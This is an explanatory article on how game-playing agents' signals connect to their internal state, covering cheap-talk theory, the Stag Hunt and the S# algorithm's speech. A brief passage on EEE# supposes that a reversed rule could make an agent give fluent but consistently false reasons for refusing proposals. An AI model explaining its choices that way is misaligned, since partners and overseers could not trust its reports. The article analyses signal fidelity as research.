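# Connecting an agent's signals to its internal state and actions: hand-coded and learned mappings

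## What makes a signal meaningful

Two players must decide separately whether to cooperate, and before they act, one says what it will do. This announcement is informative if the speaker's words and action have a common source, but it is noise if the speaker picks its words at random or from something that plays no part in its decision. Nobody has to build this connection in people. For an artificial agent, meaning a program that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal or reward, somebody has to write the connection by hand, train it, or look for it afterwards in a system that learned to act without learning to speak. Work on the problem comes from game theory, reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward) and, more recently, research on language models.

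A *signal* is a message, or any other observable act, by which one agent can inform another. *Cheap talk* is signalling that does not itself lower the sender's payoff or bind the sender; *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) adds that the listener cannot verify it. In a *repeated game*, the same players play round after round, so each can react to the other's earlier actions. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation; game theorists use "strategy" in much the same sense. Its *internal state* is whatever inside it, besides its current input, determines its behaviour, such as a plan, a selected strategy, a value estimate or the activity of a neural network. The *mapping* is the rule, written or learned, that turns an internal state into a signal.

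Call the speaker's internal state z, its message m and its action a. The state produces both of the others, z → m and z → a. The listener sees m, cannot see z, and wants to know a, because its own payoff depends on it. So there are three links to worry about: from state to message (the mapping), from state to action (the policy at work), and from message to the listener's understanding. If message and action are related only through z, the best estimate the listener can make is

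P(a | m) = Σ P(a | z) · P(z | m), summed over the possible states z.

If the message m does not depend on the state z, then P(z | m) = P(z), and the listener learns nothing from the message. A second failure, which is easy to overlook, occurs when the agent's actions do not depend on the part of its state that it reports. The listener then learns nothing about what the agent will do from even a perfectly accurate report.

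### The Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt is a standard game about trust. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs, with the speaker's first in each cell:

| | Listener hunts stag | Listener hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Speaker hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

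Suppose the listener thinks the speaker will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then earns the listener p − 1.2(1 − p) on average, and hunting hare earns 0, so stag is the better choice when p is above about 0.55. If the listener starts at p = 0.5, hunting stag would earn it −0.1 on average, so it hunts hare, and the pair cannot reach the outcome they both like best.

Now let the speaker talk, and hold its behaviour fixed: it hunts stag half the time. If it says "stag" in 60% of rounds whatever it is about to do, the word is equally likely either way and the listener's belief stays at 0.5. Compare a speaker that says "stag" 90% of the time before hunting stag and 30% of the time before hunting hare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

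0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

After hearing "stag", the listener believes there is a 0.75 chance that the speaker will hunt stag. Hunting stag is then worth 0.45 on average, so cooperation is worthwhile. After hearing "hare", the listener's belief drops to 0.125 and it hunts hare. The signal is useful even though the speaker says "stag" before nearly a third of its hare hunts. Starting from even odds, the listener only needs "stag" to be more than 1.2 times as likely before a stag hunt as before a hare hunt, and here it is 3 times as likely.

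The same calculation works for some more unusual speakers. The last column gives the listener's average payoff per round if it responds as well as it can.

| Speaker | Says "stag" before stag | Says "stag" before hare | Belief after "stag" | Belief after "hare" | Listener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fairly reliable | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.27 |
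| Always honest | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always lying | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A consistent liar is as useful as an honest speaker to a listener who knows the pattern, since the listener can hunt stag whenever it hears "hare" and always be right. Farrell and Rabin give a similar example in which an employer, Rayco, must place a new hire, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Both want the job to fit her ability, which only she knows. Sally can say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, or even claim the opposite of her true ability, and still get the right job as long as Rayco understands the code.

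To carry information, a signal must depend on the agent's internal state or actions, but it need not be honest. Honesty also requires that this dependence match the ordinary meaning of the words. A listener who takes the liar's words at face value hunts stag exactly when the liar doesn't, and loses 0.6 a round on average. *Fidelity*, the degree to which an agent's signals match its internal state and its later actions, is therefore a stricter standard than informativeness.

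Let the internal state z be the speaker's plan, to hunt stag or to hunt hare, each half the time, and suppose the speaker reports its plan correctly 95% of the time. If it carries out its plans 80% of the time, the listener's belief after hearing "stag" that the speaker will hunt stag is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, well above the threshold. If it carries them out only 55% of the time, the belief is 0.545, just below the threshold, and the listener should ignore the reports even though they are as accurate as before.

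In a repeated game, the listener can estimate figures like 90% and 30% by counting what the speaker did after each message. In a single meeting with a stranger, it has no such record and must rely on the usual meaning of the words and a guess about the stranger's motives.

### Babbling

A useful code may never get started. Suppose Rayco ignores whatever Sally says. Then she loses nothing by sending messages unrelated to her ability, and if she does, Rayco is right to ignore her. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. It is called a *babbling equilibrium*, and Farrell and Rabin point out that every cheap-talk game has one. With even odds on Sally's ability, Rayco's best choice without information from her is to give her the undemanding job every time, so an able Sally always gets the wrong job. In an *informative equilibrium*, messages depend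 on what the speaker knows or intends, and the listener acts on them.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches concepts of game theory to those of reinforcement learning, translates babbling as a channel that the agents ignore. It also defines cheap talk as an extension of an existing game in which each agent observes its private information, all agents send messages simultaneously, everyone sees the messages, and only then do they act. The messages do not directly affect the payoffs. This is a problem for learning programs because two programs that begin with random messages and random reactions to them are already babbling, and the sender gains nothing by being consistent until the receiver starts to listen.

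Farrell and Rabin find the babbling outcome absurd for people who share a language and want the same thing. Their argument doesn't apply to machines that start without a language, but there is some theoretical reason to expect that these machines can learn to communicate. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses a sender that learns from its payoffs while the receiver always gives its best response. It shows that when the two have the same preferences, learning leads to informative communication even from an uninformative start. The best-responding receiver presumably helps because it exploits any faint pattern in the messages at once, which gives the sender a reason to strengthen the pattern.

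### What conflict does to dependence

The discussion so far took the speaker's signalling habits as given, but a speaker with its own interests will choose them. Farrell and Rabin call an announcement of intent *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. They call it *self-committing* if the speaker has reason to do what it said once the listener believes it. In the Stag Hunt, announcing "stag" is self-committing, as Dafoe and colleagues also note, because a partner who believes it will hunt stag, which gives the speaker reason to do the same.

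Whether "stag" is self-signalling depends on whether a hare hunter benefits when its partner hunts stag. In the table above it doesn't, because a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other player does. The economist Robert Aumann considered a version in which a hare hunter gets 8 if its partner hunts stag and 7 if its partner also hunts hare. The speaker then wants its partner to believe "stag" whatever it plans to do itself, so Aumann concluded that the announcement was worthless. Farrell and Rabin see merit in this argument but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal, and they observe that people lie less in practice than they should according to game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, a promise to cooperate fails both tests.

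Conflicting interests weaken the link between message and action. A speaker that gains by being believed will also say "stag" before hare hunts. As the rate at which it does so rises from 30% towards the 90% for stag hunts, the listener's belief after "stag" falls back towards 0.5. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare state that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium is uninformative.

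Most situations lie somewhere in between, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic analysis of them. A sender knows a number θ, say between 0 and 1, and a receiver who does not know it must choose an action. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. (The private knowledge here is a fact about the world rather than the sender's own plan, but the same reasoning about incentives applies.) Bias does not always make communication useless, but it does prevent the sender from credibly reporting exact figures. If the receiver believed them, the sender would add b, the receiver would learn to subtract b, the sender would add more, and so on without end.

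That argument shows only that *exact* messages fail. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the range into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the number lies in. Suppose b = 0.1, all numbers are equally likely, and losses grow with the square of the error. If the sender says "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, the receiver's best responses are the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees 0.25 would like the action 0.35, but can get only 0.15 by telling the truth or 0.65 by exaggerating. Since 0.15 is closer, it tells the truth. Coarse messages keep the sender honest because the only available exaggeration would move the action too far. With two intervals the dividing line falls at 0.5 − 2b, so the "low" interval shrinks as the bias grows. At b = 0.25 it vanishes and only babbling is left.

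Sobel and Crawford also showed, under further assumptions, that both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better in that equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) tested whether agents that only learn from reward, and have no theory of one another, would behave like this. They had two simple reinforcement learners play the game. The sender observed one of six states, spaced 0.2 apart from 0 to 1, and sent one of six messages; the receiver saw the message and chose one of eleven actions. Each learner was a table of estimated values, one for each pair of observation and response. After every play, it moved the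 relevant entry a tenth of the way towards the reward it had just received. It mostly chose the response with the highest estimate, with some random exploration that faded over time. Neither learner had any memory of earlier rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran the experiment 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5, and a typical pair settled down in under a million rounds.

They measured the result by *normalised mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about the state that the message removes. It is 0 for babbling and 1 when the message gives the state away completely. (The same measure puts the 90/30 speaker of the Stag Hunt at about 0.3.)

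Nearly all the pairs ended in or very near a Nash equilibrium, and their messages became steadily less informative as the bias grew. Above a bias of 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this six-state version. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners settled on the most or second most informative equilibrium. Below 0.1, full disclosure is an equilibrium because overstating the number by one step of 0.2 would overshoot what the sender wants, but the learners reached it only when the bias was almost zero. More exploration brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

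These learners are tiny, so they offer only limited evidence, but they learned their mapping from reward alone, in a game where the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflicted. The broad pattern persisted when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of states, the number of messages and the shape of the losses. However, when low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this, but evidently a learned signal can be informative and still leave the receiver worse off.

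Learning may also fail to converge. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues analyse, where only the sender learns, misaligned preferences leave no stable outcome, and learning cycles instead. Communication during these cycles stays highly informative, and payoffs are higher than in any fixed equilibrium. If that is right, conflict need not destroy the dependence between state and message, but it may keep changing it, and a listener would have to track the changes. The receiver in that model does so by assumption, but a person reading messages from a machine might not.

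### Common ground

Condorelli and Furlan had to renumber the messages to compare runs, because message 4 might stand for the lowest state in one run and the highest in another. This does no harm within a pair from the same run. But if a sender from one run were paired with a receiver from another, the receiver would misread the messages, even though they would still depend on the state just as strongly.

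The mismatched pair lacks *common ground*, which Dafoe and colleagues describe as background knowledge that participants presume they share, such as a vocabulary, a picture of the physical world, or a way of representing the task. Without any, they write, "all signals will be meaningless", and this holds even when the agents want exactly the same thing. Common ground takes a lot of work to build but makes later communication easier. Scuba divers use a small set of hand signs, each with one precise meaning, because they have few things to say and mistakes are dangerous. American Sign Language takes far longer to learn but can express nearly anything. Machines communicating with each other can use fixed protocols or develop their own code, which people will probably not be able to read. Dafoe and colleagues think that establishing common ground between humans and machines is perhaps the greatest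 challenge.

A shared natural language gives people a large advantage in communicating. According to Farrell and Rabin, a listener starts with the literal meaning of a message and then asks why the speaker would want it believed. Such a listener may disbelieve the message but will understand it. An artificial agent may fail to understand a message or fail to believe it, and the two failures need separate remedies. Researchers who train networks to communicate therefore test separately for *positive signalling*, where a sender's messages depend on what it observes or is about to do, and *positive listening*, where the messages change what the receiver does.

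### Three requirements

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, developed S# (pronounced "S sharp"), an algorithm designed to use cheap talk to cooperate with people in repeated games. At the start of every round, each player could send messages from a fixed list, and saw its partner's messages only after sending its own. Crandall and colleagues argued that for such signals to help an algorithm cooperate with people in arbitrary games, the signals should be connected to its actual behaviour, people should be able to understand them, and the mechanism that generates them should not depend on the particular game.

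The demand for a connection to behaviour, which Crandall and colleagues elsewhere call "fidelity between signals and actions", covers two of the links. The message has to follow the internal state, and that state has to govern the action. High fidelity is good for the listener but only sometimes good for the speaker, because an agent that honestly reveals its internal state can be exploited. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each would rather the other swerved. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give, a driver who truthfully announces that it will swerve gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5, whereas each would get 1 if both swerved.

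A message is understandable if its listener can interpret it. This requirement rules out private codes like those of the table learners, however informative they are. It also rules out too much detail. A printout of every value estimate in the agent would reflect its internal state perfectly, but would be useless to someone with a few seconds to choose a move.

The signals in the Stag Hunt example are not game-independent, because the word "stag" comes from the game itself. A designer can always write a set of phrases for one game, but they won't help in the next. A mechanism that works across games needs internal states that mean the same thing in all of them, and most learning algorithms lack such states. Crandall and colleagues observe that these algorithms' internal representations are low-level and hard to put into terms that people understand.

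## How S# turns its internal state into speech

S# avoids this problem because Crandall and colleagues built it on a learner whose internal states mean the same thing in every game. That learner, S++, comes from *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014). Crandall's goal was an algorithm that could learn to play well against any partner within a handful of interactions. When Crandall and colleagues later compared 25 algorithms on simple two-player games, only S++ was among the top performers on all six measures, in both short and long games.

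S++ is an *expert algorithm*, meaning it repeatedly chooses which of several ready-made strategies ("experts") to follow. S# adds speech and a way of reacting to the partner's speech. Without these it plays exactly as S++ does. S# has to put both layers of its internal state into words: which expert it is following and what stage that expert has reached.

### Computing the possible deals

Before the first round, S++ takes in a description of the game, including the payoffs to both players. It then looks for joint strategies, which are plans that specify what *both* players should do. It wants plans that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that neither player could get more without the other getting less. To find them, S++ temporarily treats the two players as one planner who controls both and maximises a weighted payoff,

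y = w · r_i + (1 − w) · r_−i,

where r_i is S++'s own payoff, r_−i is its partner's, and w is a number between 0 and 1. A high w gives a plan that favours S++, and a low w gives one that favours the partner.

Crandall and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The weighted payoffs are:

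| S++, partner | Payoffs | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | **4.5** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | **4.5** |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is worth 3 at every weight w, while exploiting the partner is worth 5w and being exploited is worth 5(1 − w). The best plan therefore gives (0, 5) when w is below 0.4, (3, 3) when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and (5, 0) when w is above 0.6, and mutual defection is not the best plan at any weight.

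Some games have several moves per round, and an early move changes what is possible later. S++ then solves a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of planning in which each action brings a reward and moves the world, perhaps with some randomness, into a new situation. The value of joint action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the possible next situations s′,

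where V(s′) is the value of the best joint action available in s′. In other words, S++ counts the weighted payoff now plus the expected value of carrying on as well as possible. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one move per round, so the sum drops out and only the table above is left.

Changing the weight yields only three deals here, so S++ also includes deals that alternate between two of them. Alternating between (3, 3) and (5, 0) averages (4, 1.5), and alternating between (3, 3) and (0, 5) averages (1.5, 4). Alternating between (5, 0) and (0, 5) averages (2.5, 2.5), which is worse for both players than cooperating every round. S++ leaves out cycles longer than two rounds because a partner would have trouble recognising them.

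S++ keeps five of these candidates as targets. One is the deal closest to the egalitarian solution, which here is (3, 3). Two more each give one player as much as possible while leaving the other at least its *maximin* value, the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In this game the maximin value is 1, since a defector never gets less. This rules out (5, 0), which leaves the other player with 0, so the best remaining deal for S++ is (4, 1.5). S++ picks the last two targets to spread the set out, which gives it a range of compromises.

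### Offers and punishments

Each target produces two experts. An *expectant follower* plays its own part of the plan in every round and expects the partner to do the same. For the (3, 3) target, this means always cooperating. A *trigger strategy* follows the same plan but punishes a partner that deviates from it. S++ also has three experts that do not come from these targets: a preventative strategy, a maximin strategy that secures the guaranteed payoff, and MBRL-1, a simple reinforcement learner. The version that Crandall and colleagues tested with people has thirteen experts in total.

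The punishment consists of whatever play holds the partner's best possible payoff down as far as it will go. It lasts until the partner's total payoff since the deviation is lower than it would have been had the partner kept to the offer. Suppose the partner defects once against the (3, 3) offer. It gets 5 in that round instead of 3. S++ then defects, and the partner can do no better than defect too and get 1. After k rounds of punishment the partner has 5 + k points, whereas complying would have given it 3(k + 1). One round of punishment leaves it level, at 6 points either way. Two rounds leave it with 7 instead of 9, so S++ stops after two. (If the partner accepts its punishment and cooperates, it gets 0 and one round is enough.)

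Unequal offers take longer to enforce. Suppose the offer alternates between (3, 3) and (5, 0), and the partner defects in a round when both should have cooperated. Complying would have earned it 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. Mutual defection earns it only a little less, at 1 a round, so by the same arithmetic the punishment must last six rounds. An offer of (5, 0) in every round is unenforceable, since the partner gets 0 by complying and at least 1 by always defecting. This is presumably why S++ uses the maximin value as a floor for two of its targets.

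Punishment also leaves S++ with fewer points. Over the round of betrayal and the two rounds of punishment, it earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points, whereas continued cooperation would have earned 9. It would do much better if the partner knew about the punishment in advance and never triggered it. A partner can learn the rule of a silent trigger strategy only from the agent's actions, and a person who sees S++ defect for two rounds may not realise that a rule exists.

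### Choosing an expert

S++ decides which expert to follow by *aspiration learning*. It maintains an aspiration level α, the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. For each expert it also computes a potential ρ, the highest payoff that it could expect from following that expert. S++ considers only experts whose potential reaches its aspiration:

E(t) = {experts e_j for which ρ_j(t) ≥ α(t)}.

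It chooses from this set by *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough without searching for the best. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, which presents the selection rule that S++ builds on, takes the notion of a target payoff from the social scientist Herbert Simon. S++ follows the chosen expert for m rounds, earns an average payoff R, and then moves its aspiration towards R:

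α ← λ^m · α + (1 − λ^m) · R,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the aspiration changes.

Suppose S++ begins with α = 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and λ^m is 0.9. The fair experts have a potential of only 3, so S++ rules them out and tries something more ambitious, such as the (4, 1.5) offer. If the partner refuses and both defect, R is 1, and over four updates the aspiration falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97, at which point the fair experts qualify. If S++ picks one and the partner cooperates, R is 3, above the aspiration, so S++ is satisfied. The aspiration rises towards 3 but does not pass it, so the fair expert stays eligible. Crandall and colleagues saw this kind of sequence when they paired two copies of S++ in the game of Chicken. Each copy first tried to bully the other, and turned to fair experts when that failed.

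This stability helps keep the speech that S# later adds honest, because an agent that stays with whatever is working will usually still be doing what it said it would do. If it switched strategies often, it could report its current strategy accurately and still mislead its partner about the next round.

### From events to sentences

S# generates its speech with *Mealy machines* and computes one for each expert. A Mealy machine is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them in response to events. Each transition can also produce an output. In S#, the outputs are *speech acts*, messages from a fixed list that includes proposals, threats and praise.

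Crandall and colleagues describe the machine for a trigger strategy. The best source of concrete wording is the forerunner of S#, which Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues ran with a small humanoid robot called Nao in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (2015). The table follows the (3, 3) trigger strategy through one betrayal, with sample lines from the forerunner.

| Round | What the players do | Internal event | Kind of message | Sample line |
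|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | S# selects this expert | Proposal and threat | "Let's cooperate with each other", followed by a warning of punishment |
| 1 | Both cooperate | Payoff of 3 meets the aspiration | Praise | "Excellent!" |
| 2 | Partner defects | Partner has profited from deviating (5 instead of 3) | Complaint, then notice of punishment | "You will pay for this!" |
| 3 | Both defect | Partner earns less than by complying, but its total is level (6 and 6) | Pleasure at the punishment | "Take that!" |
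| 4 | Both defect | Partner's total is now lower (7 instead of 9) | Forgiveness | "I forgive you" |
| 5 | Both cooperate | Payoff of 3 meets the aspiration | Praise | "Great!" |

Because S# speaks only at the start of a round, the partner hears about each event just before the next move.

When S# finds that its partner has profited from deviating, its trigger strategy switches from offer to punishment and its speech machine announces the punishment. The same calculation therefore produces both the announcement and S#'s defection, so the partner does not have to trust S#'s good intentions.

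The machine also takes into account whether a partner gains by not doing what S# expected. S# voices dissatisfaction either way, but it threatens and punishes the partner only if the partner gained.

Some of the states only count rounds. In the forerunner's machine for a fair offer, each of the first five satisfactory rounds triggers a word of praise. The sixth triggers no message, and the seventh triggers a remark that the pair are getting rich and should continue. After that, the machine produces no messages as long as things go well. A human partner would probably find praise after every round irritating, or stop noticing it.

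Announcements that S# makes under one expert may stop being true when S++ switches to another. Suppose S# has just threatened two rounds of punishment and then selects an expert that cooperates at once. The threat was accurate when S# made it, but the punishment will not happen. In the forerunner of S#, Oudah and colleagues handled this by adding lines for the switch itself, such as "I've changed my mind". If the switch leaves a promised punishment undone, the robot says it will let the partner off this time. These lines tell the partner that the threat has lapsed, which keeps its picture of the agent roughly up to date.

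### Events and wording

The emotional language in these lines doesn't correspond to anything in S#. A comparison of two payoffs triggers the line expressing pleasure at punishing S#'s partner, but S# has no state for pleasure.

In a later experiment, reported in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) split the mapping into two steps. S# first turns its internal state into one of a short list of events, such as "the partner profited from its defection" or "the algorithm forgives its partner". A *persona* then supplies the words. The researchers wrote a considerate persona called Carnegie, a rude one called Biff and a matter-of-fact one called Spock. A fourth, Thumper, never speaks. After S# has punished its partner, Carnegie apologises, Biff gloats and Spock reports, "I punished u."

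All three lines carry the same information about what S# has done. They contradict one another as reports of feeling, and none of those reports is true. So one part of a sentence can be faithful to S#'s state while another is not. The part that names the event depends on that state, while the rest is style that the designers added for its effect on people. Spock's lines are probably the closest to a plain readout.

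The events are only as accurate as the rules that detect them. In the same work, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues built EEE#, which talks in the same way as S# but chooses its experts differently. When EEE# turns down a proposal, some personas have to say either that the proposal is bad or that the partner is untrustworthy. As Oudah and colleagues state the rule, the agent blames the proposal when it promises more than any expert is expected to earn, and cites distrust when it promises less. This is the reverse of a sensible rule, because the only reason to refuse such a high payoff is the suspicion that the partner won't keep the deal. The mistake may be only in the write-up. But if the code also reversed the comparison, the agent would give fluent but consistently false reasons for its refusals, and its play would not reveal the mistake.

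### One machine for many games

None of the events in the Prisoner's Dilemma trace mentions prisoners, or anything else peculiar to that game. Crandall and colleagues tied the speech to five general ideas, each of which has a counterpart in the calculations of S++:

| Idea | What S++ computes | What S# can express |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing performance | Payoff compared with the aspiration level | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction |
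| Fairness | How an expert's target divides the payoffs | Whether a deal is fair or favours one side |
| Expectations | The part that the joint plan assigns to each player | Proposals, and complaints about broken ones |
| Punishment | Move from offer to punishment | Threats and notice of punishment |
| Forgiveness | Return from punishment to offer | Forgiveness and a renewed proposal |

S++ recomputes every item in the middle column for each game, but the items keep their meaning. A partner has "profited from deviating" if it earned more in total than it would have by complying. The machine responds to that event regardless of whether the partner deviated by confessing to a crime, refusing to swerve or hoarding electricity. Crandall and colleagues also computed the possible deals for two players who share a small power grid, and found a range of compromises similar to that in the Prisoner's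 Dilemma.

Proposals are the exception, because they have to tell the partner what to do. In simple games, S# names the moves. Each round has a single pair of actions, so "let's always play" plus the labels of those actions is a complete plan. An alternating deal needs only two pairs.

This doesn't work in games with several moves per round, such as the Block Game. Two players share nine blocks of three shapes and three colours, each block marked with a number, and take turns picking until each has three. A set scores the sum of its numbers if its blocks all share a colour, all share a shape, or have neither in common. Any other set loses points. A full plan would have to specify which block each player takes at every turn and what to do if the other takes the wrong one, which is not how people talk.

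In such games S# describes the payoffs that a plan leads to and lets the partner work out the moves. If the two players would get similar payoffs, it calls the plan "cooperative" or "fair". Otherwise it says that "you" or "I" get the higher payoff. This shorter description is easier to understand but less exact. In the Block Game, both players can collect mixed sets worth 18 points in every round, which looks fair. But they would average 25 each if one took the squares, worth 40 points, and the other took the triangles, worth 10, and they swapped every round. A partner who hears only "let's cooperate" could reasonably settle for 18. For such deals, the forerunner of S# therefore also announced that the players should take turns, and whose turn it was to get more.

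S# relies here on common ground with people. The word "fair" narrows down the possible plans, and the partner has to work out which one is meant from their own understanding of the game. Crandall and colleagues found that such descriptions were enough for people to cooperate with an early version of S# in the Block Game.

### Listening

The forerunner took no notice of what its partner said. S# does, by adding a filter to the choice of experts. When the partner proposes a plan, S# works out which experts are *congruent* with it, meaning that their own plan matches the proposal. It then chooses from

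E(t) = {congruent experts e_j for which ρ_j(t) ≥ α(t)}.

If this set is empty, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would.

Suppose S# has an aspiration of 2.8 and the partner proposes that both always cooperate. The two experts with the (3, 3) target match the proposal, and their potential of 3 exceeds the aspiration, so S# picks one of them. If its aspiration were 3.5, neither would qualify, and S# would keep looking for a better option. A proposal can narrow S#'s choice of experts but doesn't lower its aspiration, so it can't lead S# to accept a deal that S++ would have rejected.

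In simple games, S# tests for congruence by comparing two sequences of moves. In complex games, it has to interpret words like "fair", just as its partner does. It takes them to mean plans whose payoffs are close to the *Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this product is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 for mutual cooperation and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the (4, 1.5) deal, so "fair" means mutual cooperation. The designers chose this definition, and a partner with another idea of fairness may agree to a different plan from the one S# means.

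### Honesty and exploitation

How much S# risks by revealing its state depends on which expert it is following.

Reporting its state faithfully helps S# when it uses a trigger strategy, but exposes a weakness when it uses an expectant follower. Crandall and colleagues designed the trigger strategy's punishment so that the partner's best response is to keep to the offer. A selfish partner that fully understands the strategy will therefore cooperate, and S# loses nothing by explaining it. An expectant follower never punishes, so a partner that knew it was facing a (3, 3) follower could defect in every round and collect 5 points instead of 3, at least until S# became dissatisfied and switched to another expert. In the forerunner, fair followers propose cooperation without a threat and respond to betrayal with reproaches about selfishness and friendship. A shrewd listener could learn from these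 lines that no punishment is coming.

Crandall and colleagues responded by making S# fall silent when its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. Besides limiting exploitation, this copies people, who use the silent treatment as a punishment. For EEE#, Oudah and colleagues (2018) give a formula in which the probability of speaking is

1 − 0.1 · b, for b from 0 to 9,

where b is the number of times the partner has failed to follow a proposal. After three such failures the agent speaks 70% of the time, and after nine only 10%.

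The rule affects whether S# speaks but not the content of its messages. S# could have protected itself by bluffing, for instance by threatening punishment while following an expert that never punishes, but that would have made its real threats less believable too. Silence keeps the remaining messages reliable, but it protects S# slowly, because a partner has to ignore several proposals before silence makes much difference. I expect the threat of punishment to provide most of S#'s protection, and silence to matter mainly when S# is following an expert that does not punish.

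Listening also carries a risk, because a partner could keep proposing mutual cooperation and then defect every time. S# accepts this proposal whenever its aspiration is 3 or less, and being cheated lowers its payoff and then its aspiration, which makes the proposal even easier to accept. S# therefore tracks its partner's honesty and listens less often the more the partner breaks its own proposals.

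EEE# handles the problem more gradually. Suppose a partner's proposal promises an average payoff v, and a congruent expert has so far earned an estimated U. EEE# values that expert at

W · v + (1 − W) · U, where W = 1 / (1 + κ/9),

and κ is the number of rounds for which it has followed the expert. At first κ is 0 and W is 1, so EEE# takes the promise at face value. If the promise is 3 but the expert actually earns 1 per round, the estimate is 2 after nine rounds and 1.5 after 27. In effect, EEE# starts by trusting the literal meaning of the message and gradually replaces it with experience. It extends full credit to a stranger, however, and a partner who meets it only briefly can take advantage of that.

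### Why the mapping was easy

Crandall and colleagues describe S# as voicing the "stream of consciousness" of its decision-making. It can do this because S++ already made its decisions in terms of ideas that people have words for. Choosing an expert amounts to choosing how to divide the payoffs, which people discuss as fairness. A trigger strategy is either making an offer or punishing, and people have words for both and for moving between them. The aspiration level separates satisfaction from disappointment. The designers therefore had to write a short dictionary but did not have to discover what any of the states meant.

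The experts are also easier to turn into speech because they contain plans for both players. S++ computes the partner's part before the game starts, so when it says "let's", it is describing a joint plan it already has. An ordinary reinforcement learner stores information about its own actions, such as how much reward each has earned. It may have learned to cooperate without representing that its partner is supposed to cooperate too, in which case it would have no plan to propose and no standard for calling the partner's behaviour a betrayal.

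Oudah and colleagues (2015) distinguished *feedback* talk, which comments on what has happened, from *planning* talk, which concerns what the agent will do or wants its partner to do. They expected that most learning algorithms could produce feedback with some careful thought. Even an agent with only a table of estimated values can detect that a round went worse than it expected. They cite an earlier simulated robot that paused when several actions had similar estimated values, so that its human teacher could see it was unsure. Planning talk requires a plan that can be stated briefly, and they thought most algorithms too cryptic for that. People also turned out to need planning talk, since feedback alone did little to help them cooperate with the robot.

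The mapping was easy because the designers had built S++ from the concepts of compromise, punishment and satisfaction, and had given it a complete description of each game from which to compute them. A deep network trained on reward alone may come to behave as if it were punishing a partner, but none of its variables is labeled as punishment. Researchers can extract a state machine from such a network, but they must then work out what each state represents.

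## What S# achieved with people, and the limits of hand-coding

A hand-coded mapping from state to speech is useful only if people act on what they hear. S++ needed help cooperating with people. When Crandall and colleagues paired silent S++ with people in four repeated games, the pairs cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, although two copies of S++ soon learn to cooperate with each other. People who played other people without talking did not cooperate consistently either.

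### Feedback and planning

In 2015, Oudah and colleagues tested talk with the forerunner of S#, in the Block Game and in a maze with the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the maze, the players start in opposite corners and each tries to reach the other's corner. A player earns 30 points for arriving and loses one for every step. The shortest route goes through Gate A, which lets only one player through per round. A player who gets through it alone scores 22, while the other must take the longest route and scores 0. If both use the slightly longer route through Gate B, each scores 16. If both head for Gate A, it closes and each scores 7.

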